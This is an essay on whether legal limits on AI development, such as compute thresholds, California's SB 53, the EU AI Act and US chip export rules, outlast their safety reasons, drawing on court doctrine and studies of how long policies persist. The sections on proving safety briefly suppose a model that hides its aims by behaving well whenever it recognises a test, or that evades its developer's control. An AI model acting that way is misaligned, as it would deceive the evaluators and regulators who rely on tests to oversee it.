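# Whether legal restrictions on AI development outlast the safety reasons for them

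## What restrictions on AI development are and which legal forms they take

Legal restrictions on AI development are rules that limit who may build advanced artificial intelligence, what they must do first, or how much computing power they may use. Governments usually justify these rules on safety grounds. For example, a very capable model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might evade the control of the company that made it. Such a claim about danger is the restriction's safety rationale. The rationale can stop supporting the restriction if researchers solve the problem or find that they misjudged it, but the law remains in place until someone repeals it.

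Suppose a legislature bars anyone from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation because researchers doubt they could control a larger one. Ten years later, most of those researchers think the problem is solved. The legislature might then repeal the law, or an agency might raise the limit until it no longer restricts anyone. The law might also stay in place because the people who could end it have other priorities, or because some firms have come to prefer a market with a limit. No AI law has yet clearly lost its safety rationale, so most of the evidence on whether restrictions outlast their safety reasons comes from other fields and applies to AI only by analogy. It is easier to establish what AI laws now require and who would have to agree to end them.

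### Training compute and FLOP

Most of these laws use training compute to determine which models they cover. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which involves running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, while a compute cap, as in the case above, is an amount above which nobody may train a model.

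FLOP measures the total number of operations performed, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. People often confuse the two. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which would make every threshold a measure of speed instead of total computation. For example, 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s (about what an Nvidia H100 manages) and running at 40% of that rating, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

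Lawmakers like to use training compute as the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. It also loosely tracks capability, and small firms and universities can't afford enough of it to be covered by the restrictions. But compute is only a proxy, and its relation to capability changes as algorithms improve. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace held for the ten years of the imagined law, a developer who stayed just under the cap could get results that would have taken roughly ten thousand times as much computation when the law passed. A compute cap can therefore stay in force after the danger has passed, or fail to cover dangerous systems that developers have learned to train with less compute.

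A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as training budgets grow. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These projections are guesses, but the number of models above the threshold is very likely to grow. A law that at first applies to a few large developers may cover much of the industry by the time anyone asks whether it is still necessary.

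### From disclosure to prohibition

The lightest restriction is a disclosure duty, which lets the developer do what it likes as long as it publishes its safety plans or reports accidents. An audit duty adds an outsider who checks whether the developer followed those plans. Under a developer licence, the firm may not train or release a certain class of model until an official approves it. A compute cap sets a limit on computing power that no official can waive. An outright ban prohibits the activity at any scale.

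Export controls on chips, which apply to hardware and to buyers in particular countries, don't fit this scale well. They may hardly affect an American developer, but they can restrict a Chinese one more than anything in European or Californian law.

Nearly all the restrictions that governments have enacted for their own developers are light. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills and the EU's code of practice, and found that the heaviest proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

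### The main laws

**European Union.** The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, places duties on companies that offer "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Companies above the threshold must test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but does not need permission to train the model. It may argue that the model is harmless despite its size. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission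 has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer of such a model to publish a transparency report when it releases one, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic under the act if there is a foreseeable and material chance that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses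 above $1 billion. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The act's opening findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as safety reasons for the law, so anyone who later argues that those reasons no longer apply will have a record of them.

**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's definitions closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers get 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The larger difference is the role of the state's financial regulator, where a new office will administer the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance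 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act gives the regulator broad power to write and enforce rules. Developers' duties in New York could therefore grow or shrink without a new vote in the legislature.

**Illinois.** SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses the same template but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement as a significant further step. Lawmakers had included outside evaluation in earlier versions of the California and New York bills but removed it from the final ones. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the audits start a year later, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation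 and $3 million for later ones.

In 2023, seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which apply to services open to the public in China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, the filing works much like permission to launch. The measures do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they restrict release but place few limits on training.

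**United States chip controls.** Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China. A rule that took effect in November 2026 extends this requirement to chips that never enter China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit measures capacity, so it is closer to FLOP/s than to FLOP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the 40% utilisation used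 above, 750 H100s would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's, so this rule applies at a far smaller scale than the others. Its declared purpose is to deny computing power to rival states, and solving the problem of controlling AI would not by itself remove that reason.

### No licence to train

None of these laws requires developers to obtain a licence before training a model, and none caps compute. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. The US government came closer to licensing than before in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find large numbers of software vulnerabilities. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* recounts reports of a plan to require government clearance before some models were released, which a senior White House official compared to the Food and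 Drug Administration's review of medicines. According to CSIS, the order issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access.

The November chip rule comes closest to a training licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule covers remote computing used to train models for entities in the listed countries. But whoever supplies or runs the hardware must get the licence, and a developer that trains models for American or European customers doesn't need one. New York will also require large developers to register, though how closely this resembles a licence depends on whether the state can refuse a registration.

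Licences and caps are the restrictions most likely to shut firms out of the market, but no legislature has yet tried either on its own developers. This limits what anyone can learn from AI law itself.

### Who can undo each legal form

A legal restriction stays in force after the reason for it lapses unless somebody acts to remove it. Each additional person who must consent to the removal may be busy, cautious, or better off with the restriction in place, so the legal form matters as much as the content. The forms below are ordered roughly from the fewest required consents to the most.

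A **company pledge** requires only the company's own decision. Leading AI developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and any of them can withdraw with some damage to its reputation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of such pledges into duties that the state can enforce. A large developer in California must now have a safety plan, though it may still rewrite the plan if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

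A **funding condition** ties public money to some behaviour. The best-known one in AI policy works against restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with AI laws it considered onerous. A government could also use a funding condition to restrict AI development, for example by reserving grants for laboratories that accept audits. The agency that attached the condition can usually drop it, unless the legislature wrote it into the spending law.

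An **executive order** lasts only as long as presidents want it to. President Biden's order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. State legislators borrowed its 10^26 figure, which is now in a California statute that remains in force although the Trump administration opposes state AI laws. This is only one comparison, and different politicians control the two governments, but it shows that a restriction that is easy to undo can end for reasons unrelated to whether the danger has passed.

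An **agency rule** takes more work to repeal. For an ordinary rule, an American agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. The process is faster for export rules. BIS put its November rule into effect on publication and took comments for 60 days afterwards. Officials can also loosen a licensing rule without changing its text. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Rules can expand just as quietly. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its controls, and it had backed a bill to change the law on remote access. WilmerHale's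 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS appears to claim that wider authority in the new rule anyway.

A **statute** must be passed by a legislature. In Washington, a bill goes through committees and then needs the approval of both chambers and the president, or of two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a package that, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into eleven bills, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor. A repeal has to go through the same process, though perhaps with fewer committees. Some members of Congress now want to put chip controls into statute. Lau and colleagues report that the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and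 that no later president could relax the ban by approving licences.

A state legislature and governor can repeal a state statute on their own, but Congress can also displace it with federal law, which lawyers call preemption, without the state's consent. In the EU, the Commission must propose a repeal, and the Parliament and the member governments must then both pass it. A statute can also give another body a role in changing it. The AI Act lets the Commission move the 10^25 threshold itself, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

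A **treaty** is an agreement between governments. No treaty limits AI training today. Ending such a treaty for every party would require the consent of all of them, or of as many as its text specified. However, President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, so a treaty may be harder to amend than a statute but easier for a president to leave. If Congress had passed a statute to implement the treaty domestically, that statute would still bind American developers after withdrawal, until Congress repealed it.

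## When the safety reason for a law has lapsed, and who can say so

Whoever has the power to end a restriction must still decide whether the reason for it has gone. People who agree that it has may disagree about what to do next, because one may mean that the danger was imaginary and another that the law can no longer prevent it.

### A definition of lapse

The safety reason for a restriction has lapsed when, on the best evidence available at the time, the restriction no longer reduces the original danger enough to justify the burdens it imposes. The reduction is the harm expected from that danger each year without the restriction, minus the harm expected with it. The reason can lapse without anyone in authority noticing.

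Suppose licensing AI developers cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI accident from 2% to 0.5%. Every developer then adopts a new technique that lowers the chance to 0.1%, with or without licensing. Licensing no longer reduces the risk, so the safety reason for it has lapsed, even though a 0.1% chance of catastrophe remains.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for AI, but the definition settles some points that people often confuse. A low accident rate under the law estimates only H₁ and is little evidence about H₀. Only the original danger counts, so protecting jobs may be a good new reason to keep a compute cap, but it doesn't stop the safety rationale from lapsing. The definition also includes cost, so two people with identical estimates of the danger can disagree about whether lapse has occurred.

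The definition refers to evidence because the truth about a danger may come out late or never. There was never a good reason to ban something harmless, but if the evidence at the time pointed to danger, the rationale for the ban lapses only when the evidence no longer does, and new evidence can restore it.

### Five ways a reason can go

The simplest case is one in which the danger never existed. A legislature might ban a training method because early experiments suggested that it made models deceptive, and researchers might later trace the result to a flaw in the test. The legislature should then repeal the ban without replacing it.

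If the danger was real and researchers have found a way to prevent it, repealing the restriction could bring it back, because a developer that finds the solution slow or expensive has a reason to skip it. Unless the solution is so cheap and useful that everyone would adopt it anyway, the sensible response is to replace the restriction with a requirement to use the solution.

Sometimes a law is no longer needed because another measure prevents the same harm. Suppose lawmakers adopted a compute cap because a large model might help someone make a biological weapon. Later, every company that sells synthetic DNA has to screen its orders, and a would-be attacker can no longer buy the materials. A large model could still provide the same information, but the cap now adds little protection. The legislature can drop the cap for as long as the screening continues, and a careful one would write that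 condition into the repeal. However, each measure can look unnecessary while the other is in place, so the legislature could end up repealing both.

Compute thresholds are especially prone to another failure, in which the danger persists but the legal test no longer identifies the models that pose it. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy paper, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) expect this to happen by default. Besides better algorithms, they point to distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and to extra computation when a model answers, either of which can make a model below the threshold dangerous. They consider it entirely plausible that one threshold will cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones. Repealing the law would then remove protection against the dangerous models, and leaving it unchanged would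 burden the safe ones for no reason. The law would need a new threshold or a second test. Arnold and Bernardo favour keeping compute as a first filter and adding evaluations of what a model can do, which track risk more closely.

A restriction can also become futile because others went ahead. If a foreign laboratory publishes a model more capable than any the law permits, and anyone can download it, the danger may be greater than when the law passed, but the restriction does almost nothing to reduce it. A legislature might then repeal the law and spend money on defences instead, or seek a treaty, but it would have no grounds for announcing that AI is safe. A restriction is seldom completely futile, because a cap on capability may still reduce the number of such models or buy some time. A domestic developer that wants the cap removed also has a reason to exaggerate foreign progress.

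The claim that a law's safety reason has lapsed is therefore a poor guide to what should be done about the law. A developer could testify that California's 10^26 threshold is obsolete because it covers harmless models, and argue that the state should raise or repeal it. A safety campaigner could also testify that it is obsolete, but on the grounds that it misses dangerous models and the state should lower it.

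### Models that have become ordinary

A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier when the EU adopted its compute threshold in 2024. Two years later, the largest models had been trained with more than five times as much computation, which raises the question of whether the safety reason for covering the older model has lapsed.

The passage of time alone doesn't show that the safety reason for a law has lapsed. Several years of public use of a model without serious harm would be some evidence, and so would defenders having had the same tools as attackers throughout. If copies of a model are freely available everywhere, restricting it may be futile even if it is dangerous. Evidence about a 2024 model also doesn't carry over to a new one trained with the same amount of computation, because algorithms have improved since.

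The safety reason for a law can therefore lapse for only some of the models it covers. Arnold and Bernardo suggest two ways to write this into a statute. One is a purpose clause directing the regulator to stop covering models it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". The other is an exemption for individual models, such as one that has been in use for months without materially contributing to the risk, or one that people no longer use.

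### A danger that is absent because the law works

In a 2013 voting-rights case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared ending a successful protection to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet. Justice Elena Kagan repeated the comparison in her dissent in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Someone who throws the umbrella away for that reason knows H₁ and has mistaken it for H₀.

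One can estimate H₀ from the period before the law, from places that never adopted it, or from what happens when a regulator relaxes it slightly. This evidence may be scarce for AI, because very capable models did not exist for long before regulation began, and if all the large jurisdictions adopted the same compute cap, there would be nowhere to compare them with.

However, the umbrella argument, that an absence of harm may mean the law is working, isn't enough to justify a restriction, because it could defend any law. It would even support a ban on training AI models on Tuesdays, as long as no catastrophe occurred on a Tuesday. Defenders of a restriction need separate evidence that the danger still exists, such as near misses, or secure experiments in which a model without safeguards does what the restriction is meant to prevent.

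### Experts who remain divided

Suppose half of the experts put the yearly chance of catastrophe without a compute cap at 1 in 100, and the other half put it at 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 200. If nine in ten experts come to accept the lower figure, the average is still about 1 in 1,000, which is high for a catastrophe. If the average is the test, a small worried minority can therefore sustain the safety reason for the cap for a long time. The median, however, falls to 1 in a million as soon as more than half of the experts accept the lower figure.

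Neither averaging the experts' estimates nor taking the median is obviously correct. The average gives a few mistaken people a lot of influence, and the median disregards the warning when a tenth of the experts predict disaster. The evidence doesn't determine which to use, so a statute would have to specify who decides and how. Otherwise, the choice falls to whoever has the power to repeal the statute, and if they do nothing, it stays in force, just as if they had sided with the pessimists.

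### Proving that a model is safe

Unlike a chemical, an advanced AI model might behave differently because somebody is testing it, which makes it unusually difficult to show that the danger has passed.

In ordinary testing, if a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the usual rule of thumb is that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three million trials without a failure would therefore indicate a rate below about one in a million, provided the trials resemble real use. That condition fails if a model conceals its aims, because it would behave well whenever it recognised a trial. Months of harmless use outside the laboratory are better evidence, but a model with hidden aims might be waiting for a better opportunity.

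Researchers could instead use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to look for signs of what the model is trying to do. They would need to check that they had read those computations correctly, and if the check depends on the model's behaviour, they face the original problem again. They could also show that the model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks the ability or because the safeguards around it would catch the attempt. This evidence doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do, but it has to be renewed for each more capable model.

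When the evidence is this uncertain, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The restriction stays in force if the developer must show that its model is safe, but is lifted if the government must show that the model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act puts the burden on the developer of any model above its threshold. A legislature can also choose something in between. Arnold and Bernardo point out that an exemption can be presumed or require evidence, can be permanent or temporary, and can rest on the developer's own word, a third party's certificate or a regulator's approval. The developer's word is the least reliable of these three if the model might deceive its developer.

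An opponent of AI pauses can object that safety may be too hard to prove. If a law halts development until companies prove their systems are safe, and the main worry is a model that hides its intentions even under close examination, no company may be able to meet the standard without a breakthrough in interpretability. Six months wouldn't be enough time, and even decades might not be. Legislators who sincerely called the halt temporary could still have to extend it at every review.

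A law can require acceptable risk instead of proof of safety. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took this view in its 1978 Kalkar decision on a fast-breeder nuclear reactor. The court reasoned that if legislators insisted on absolute certainty, almost no technology could be licensed, and that citizens must accept some residual risk. Drug regulators likewise approve medicines that they know will injure some patients.

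The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of American food law, bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required only a "reasonable certainty" of no harm for them, but it kept the stricter standard for other additives. The Food and Drug Administration relied on that standard as recently as January 2025 to ban the dye Red No. 3, while noting that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

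This reply refutes the claim that a safety standard for AI could never be met, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A drug regulator can count injuries in a trial and compare them with the benefits, whereas a regulator of advanced AI would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, caused by a system that may be hiding the relevant facts. Even without proof about a model's aims, the AI regulator could still license the model on evidence that the safeguards would hold, or permit narrow uses one at a time. How soon a restriction could end would then depend heavily on the wording of the standard.

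### Whether a law can end by itself

An old legal maxim, *cessante ratione legis cessat ipsa lex*, holds that when the reason for a law ceases, the law itself ceases. English and American courts apply it mainly to rules made by judges. In *Funk v. United States* (1933), for example, the Supreme Court let a wife testify in her husband's defence at a federal criminal trial because it found that the old reasons for excluding her no longer held. Courts can drop rules they created, but the maxim gives them no general power to ignore a statute, because a legislature enacted it.

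Desuetude is the doctrine that a statute loses its force after long disuse. It comes from Roman law, and Scotland still recognises it for acts its parliament passed before 1707. American courts have mostly rejected it. In the 1870s the local legislature of Washington, DC, passed laws making it a crime for restaurants to refuse customers because of their race. Officials ignored those laws for about three generations, and in 1953 the Supreme Court held that the city could still prosecute under them. Desuetude also wouldn't help a developer whose regulator still enforced an obsolete restriction.

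### *Chastleton* and *Carolene Products*

The most promising American authority is the Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about rent control in Washington. Congress had imposed rent control for two years in 1919, when war work had filled the city with government employees. It extended the law in 1921, and in May 1922 it declared that the emergency still existed and renewed the law for two more years. That August a rent commission cut the rents at the Chastleton apartment house. The owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

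Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency or on particular facts "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". He reasoned that courts should respect a legislature's statement about present conditions unless it is obviously mistaken, but that a statement about the future is only a prediction. The Supreme Court observed that the government now employed fewer people in Washington and that builders might have eased the housing shortage. Holmes added that if the only issue had been whether the law was in force on the day of the decision, the Court would have had to say that it was not.

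But the case turned on conditions in 1922, so the justices sent it back for a lower court to establish the facts. They held that judges may ask whether an emergency has ended, without deciding when this one had. Justice Louis Brandeis thought the Court did not need to decide even that, because the commission had never properly notified the owners. The rent law was also unusual in that it depended on an emergency, without which the Constitution at that time protected a landlord's freedom to set rents. In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), the Court had upheld the law because circumstances had made renting out buildings in Washington a matter of public interest, and had warned that those circumstances could change.

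Fourteen years later, in *United States v. Carolene Products Co* (1938), the Supreme Court restated the principle but left it with very little force. The case concerned a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", which is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the cream. Congress had passed the ban in 1923 after committees concluded that the product left children undernourished and that shoppers mistook it for real milk. Citing *Chastleton*, Justice Harlan Stone wrote that someone may challenge a statute by showing that the facts behind it no longer exist. But he limited the inquiry to whether any known or reasonably assumed facts could support the law. If the matter is "at least debatable", the decision belongs to Congress. The Court upheld the ban and found that the evidence of danger had grown since 1923, so the passage about changed facts did not affect the result.

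The later history of filled milk shows how slowly this doctrine works. The manufacturer dealt with the nutritional complaint by adding vitamins, but in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the ban again because shoppers could still be confused. In 1972, when the act was 49 years old, a federal trial court in Illinois finally held in *Milnot Co. v. Richardson* that the ban could no longer apply to the product, since shops by then lawfully sold very similar imitations.

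An AI developer who challenged a compute cap on these grounds would have to show that no reasonable legislator could still believe in the danger. If even a few credible experts still believed in it, the government would probably win. The doctrine might help a developer when almost everyone now agrees that the danger was imaginary. It would help much less if the developer argued that the problem had been solved or that a new measure had made the cap redundant, because both claims are likely to remain debatable for years.

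*Carolene Products* leaves open the narrower argument that a particular item differs so much from the rest of a prohibited class that the reason for the ban doesn't apply to it. A developer might argue this for an ordinary model that exceeds an ageing threshold. But Stone noted that the government may answer by showing that exceptions would be too difficult to administer, and a simple numerical threshold exists partly to avoid such exceptions. A developer might do better challenging a duty to publish its safety plans, because Stone's fourth footnote suggested that courts may presume less in the government's favour when a law appears to infringe a specific constitutional right, such as free speech.

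Agency rules are somewhat more open to challenge than statutes. In *Geller v. FCC* (1979), a federal appeals court in Washington applied the reasoning of *Chastleton* to broadcasting regulations and required the FCC to reconsider rules whose original justification had disappeared. A developer can therefore demand that a regulator reconsider such a rule, though the regulator may still keep it.

### *Shelby County* and outdated formulas

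In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down part of a statute because conditions had changed. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress chose them by a formula based on voting tests and turnout in the 1960s and 1970s, and in 2006 it renewed the arrangement for another 25 years. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress must ensure that such a law "speaks to current conditions", as quoted in PBS Wisconsin's *US Supreme Court ruling voids Black majority congressional district in Louisiana*. The majority struck down the formula, so the approval requirement no longer applied anywhere. Congress could still write a new formula, but it has been unable to do so, according to The Washington Times (2026).

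*Shelby County* depended on the special position of the states. AI companies have no comparable status, which limits the parallel with a compute threshold that a legislature set years ago and never updated. The majority objected that Congress was intruding on the states' power to run elections and treating some states differently from others, so it demanded a stronger justification than ordinary business regulation needs.

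In *Callais*, decided in April 2026, the majority left a different section of the same act in force but adopted a narrower legal test for it. It cited four developments since 1986, including "vast social change", and also relied on the wording of the statute and on constitutional limits. Kagan objected that only Congress may decide when the country no longer needs the protection.

Kagan's dissent also draws a distinction that applies to drafting AI laws. The formula in *Shelby County* relied on old data and could go out of date. The section in *Callais*, as courts had applied it until then, required proof of present segregation and racial voting patterns, so successful claims became rarer as those conditions faded. She wrote that such a law "self-liquidates". A fixed compute threshold could go out of date in the same way as the *Shelby County* formula. A restriction that applies only where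 current tests show a dangerous capability would lose its effect as the danger declined, without being repealed, though it would work only as well as the tests.

### Calabresi's proposal

Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale and later a federal judge, wanted courts to go much further. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), he argued that American legislatures pass many laws and rarely revisit them, so obsolete statutes survive without majority support. He proposed that judges treat old statutes somewhat as they treat their own precedents. A court could revise or set aside a statute that no longer fitted the rest of the law and probably couldn't win a majority today, and the legislature could pass it again if it disagreed. This would shift the burden of finding votes from the opponents of an obsolete law to its supporters.

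The main objection is that judges would have to guess what a legislature would do today, and elected politicians are better placed to make that decision. Judges are also poorly equipped to decide whether researchers have solved a technical problem in AI. Calabresi tried a version of the idea as a judge in 1996, when he voted to strike down New York's old ban on assisting suicide without saying whether the state could pass it again. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment the next year, and American courts have not adopted the general power he proposed.

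## How long laws last: what the measurements show

Courts seldom strike down a statute because the reason for it has gone, so an outdated restriction usually stays in force until a legislature removes it. Economists and political scientists have measured how often legislatures do this, mostly in the United States. None of their data covers AI laws, the oldest of which are only a few years old, so the findings in this section apply to AI by analogy.

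### Survival and counterfactual persistence

Suppose a state narrowly votes in 2030 to require licences for training large AI models, and the law is still in force 50 years later. A neighbouring state narrowly rejects the same law in 2030. If the neighbour adopts it in 2034 and still has it in 2080, the first state's vote probably only brought the law forward by about four years. If the neighbour never adopts it, the first state's vote may still determine what companies can do there in 2080.

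A comparison of one pair of states could be misleading, so a researcher needs many pairs. Let survival, S₁(t), be the share of narrowly adopted laws in force *t* years after the vote, and let S₀(t) be the share of narrowly rejected laws that have since passed and are in force then. Counterfactual persistence is S₁(t) − S₀(t), the effect the first vote still has on whether a law is in force.

A developer who has to obey the law in 2080 cares whether it survives, while a legislator deciding how to vote in 2030 needs to know its counterfactual persistence. High survival with low counterfactual persistence would suggest that something other than the original vote keeps the law in place, possibly a danger that still exists.

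### Close referendums since 1900

Economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then a doctoral student at Stanford, made what he describes as the first systematic estimate of counterfactual persistence. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, he traced the history of more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900.

He couldn't simply compare all the policies that passed with all those that failed. The winners were more popular on average, and a popular policy is likely to be in force decades later whatever happened at the first vote. He therefore used a method called regression discontinuity, which works in three steps:

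1. Keep only the close votes. Freitas-Groff took referendums that ended within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50%. Bad weather or another contest on the same ballot can settle a vote that close, so the policies just above the threshold should resemble those just below it.
2. Find out what happened next. For each policy he established whether it, or some version of it, was in force in later years.
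3. Measure the jump. The chance that a policy is in force later may rise smoothly with its share of the vote. If it leaps at the threshold, where support barely changes but the legal result does, the size of the leap estimates the effect of passing.

The method fails if narrow winners and losers differ in some other way, or if somebody can manipulate the count. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) checked for both problems in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, which applied the same design to local votes on preserving open land. Towns within five points of the threshold had similar incomes and education levels whether their referendums passed or failed, and results did not bunch suspiciously on one side. A more conventional comparison of towns that passed and failed referendums gave results that differed from those of the close-vote design by an order of magnitude.

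Among the policies Zach Freitas-Groff studied, just under 80% of those that narrowly passed were in force 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap was also about 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRISS's summary of his dissertation. The gap is 100 points right after the vote by definition, so it narrowed by about 60 points over the century. Only about 20 points of that came from repeals. The other 40 came from defeated policies that passed later, many of them in the first few years or decades.

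The gap then shrinks more slowly. If it kept shrinking at the first century's average rate, it would be 16 points after 200 years (40% of 40%), but Freitas-Groff expects it to be significantly larger. He estimates that passing a policy probably adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force.

### Fading attention and obsolete policies

Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention. A referendum tends to happen when political interest in its subject is near a peak. Interest then drops back to its usual level, and few people care enough to reopen the question. This would also keep rejected policies from being adopted later. He found no evidence for two of the rival explanations, that voters changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built up their own support. He concludes that many policies are in force, or not, for reasons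 unrelated to what voters now want.

Freitas-Groff found that persistence did not vary with a policy's rated importance or with official forecasts of its effect on public finances. This suggests that laws don't last this long only because they are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. Policies were somewhat less likely to persist if they got more news coverage before the election cycle or directly affected more people. It is hard to say whether this makes AI restrictions more or less likely to last, because AI gets a great deal of coverage but a compute threshold directly binds only a small number of firms.

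His finding about obsolete policies is the most relevant to AI. When he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, the gap between policies that had narrowly passed and those that had narrowly failed grew, because legislatures often repeal obsolete policies. Suppose 80 of 100 narrowly passed policies are in force a century later, and 10 of the missing 20 had become obsolete. Without those 10, the survival rate rises from 80% to 89% (80 of 90).

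I would expect this to be weaker evidence for AI than it looks.

A rule about a machine that nobody makes any more restricts no one, so repealing it harms no one. But a compute cap that had outlasted the danger it addressed would still stop firms from training models, and any firm that benefited from the cap would have a reason to defend it. The finding may also be partly circular, since a policy is easier to recognise as obsolete once a legislature has repealed it.

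Freitas-Groff raises the possibility that technology could make a policy obsolete before political change ends it, for instance if someone resolves a catastrophic risk in another way.

His main estimate strictly applies only to close votes. He found a similar pattern in states that require a supermajority and in smaller samples from Congress and referendums abroad. In a simulation, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because more of those would have passed later anyway.

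His case studies of Congress also include failed proposals that later passed in a weaker form. AI bills are easy to weaken, since legislators can raise a threshold or drop an audit requirement. Anyone measuring how long California's veto of SB 1047 mattered would have to decide whether the milder SB 53 is a later version of the same policy or a different one.

### Narrow defeats that voters soon reversed

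A single defeat can matter little in the land-preservation votes. Gill and colleagues examined 1,640 referendums that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. In the five years after a vote, towns that had narrowly lost held on average 0.47 more referendums than towns that had narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. The researchers conclude that nearly half of the losing towns tried again and more than a quarter succeeded. That reading is slightly loose, because the figures are differences between averages, and a town that held several referendums can count more than once.

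This result is compatible with Freitas-Groff's figure of just under 40% after a century, though it looks fast by comparison. Many of the defeats in his data were also reversed early. Land preservation also probably has unusually persistent advocates, who can later propose protecting another farm, so interest in it may fade less than interest in a typical policy.

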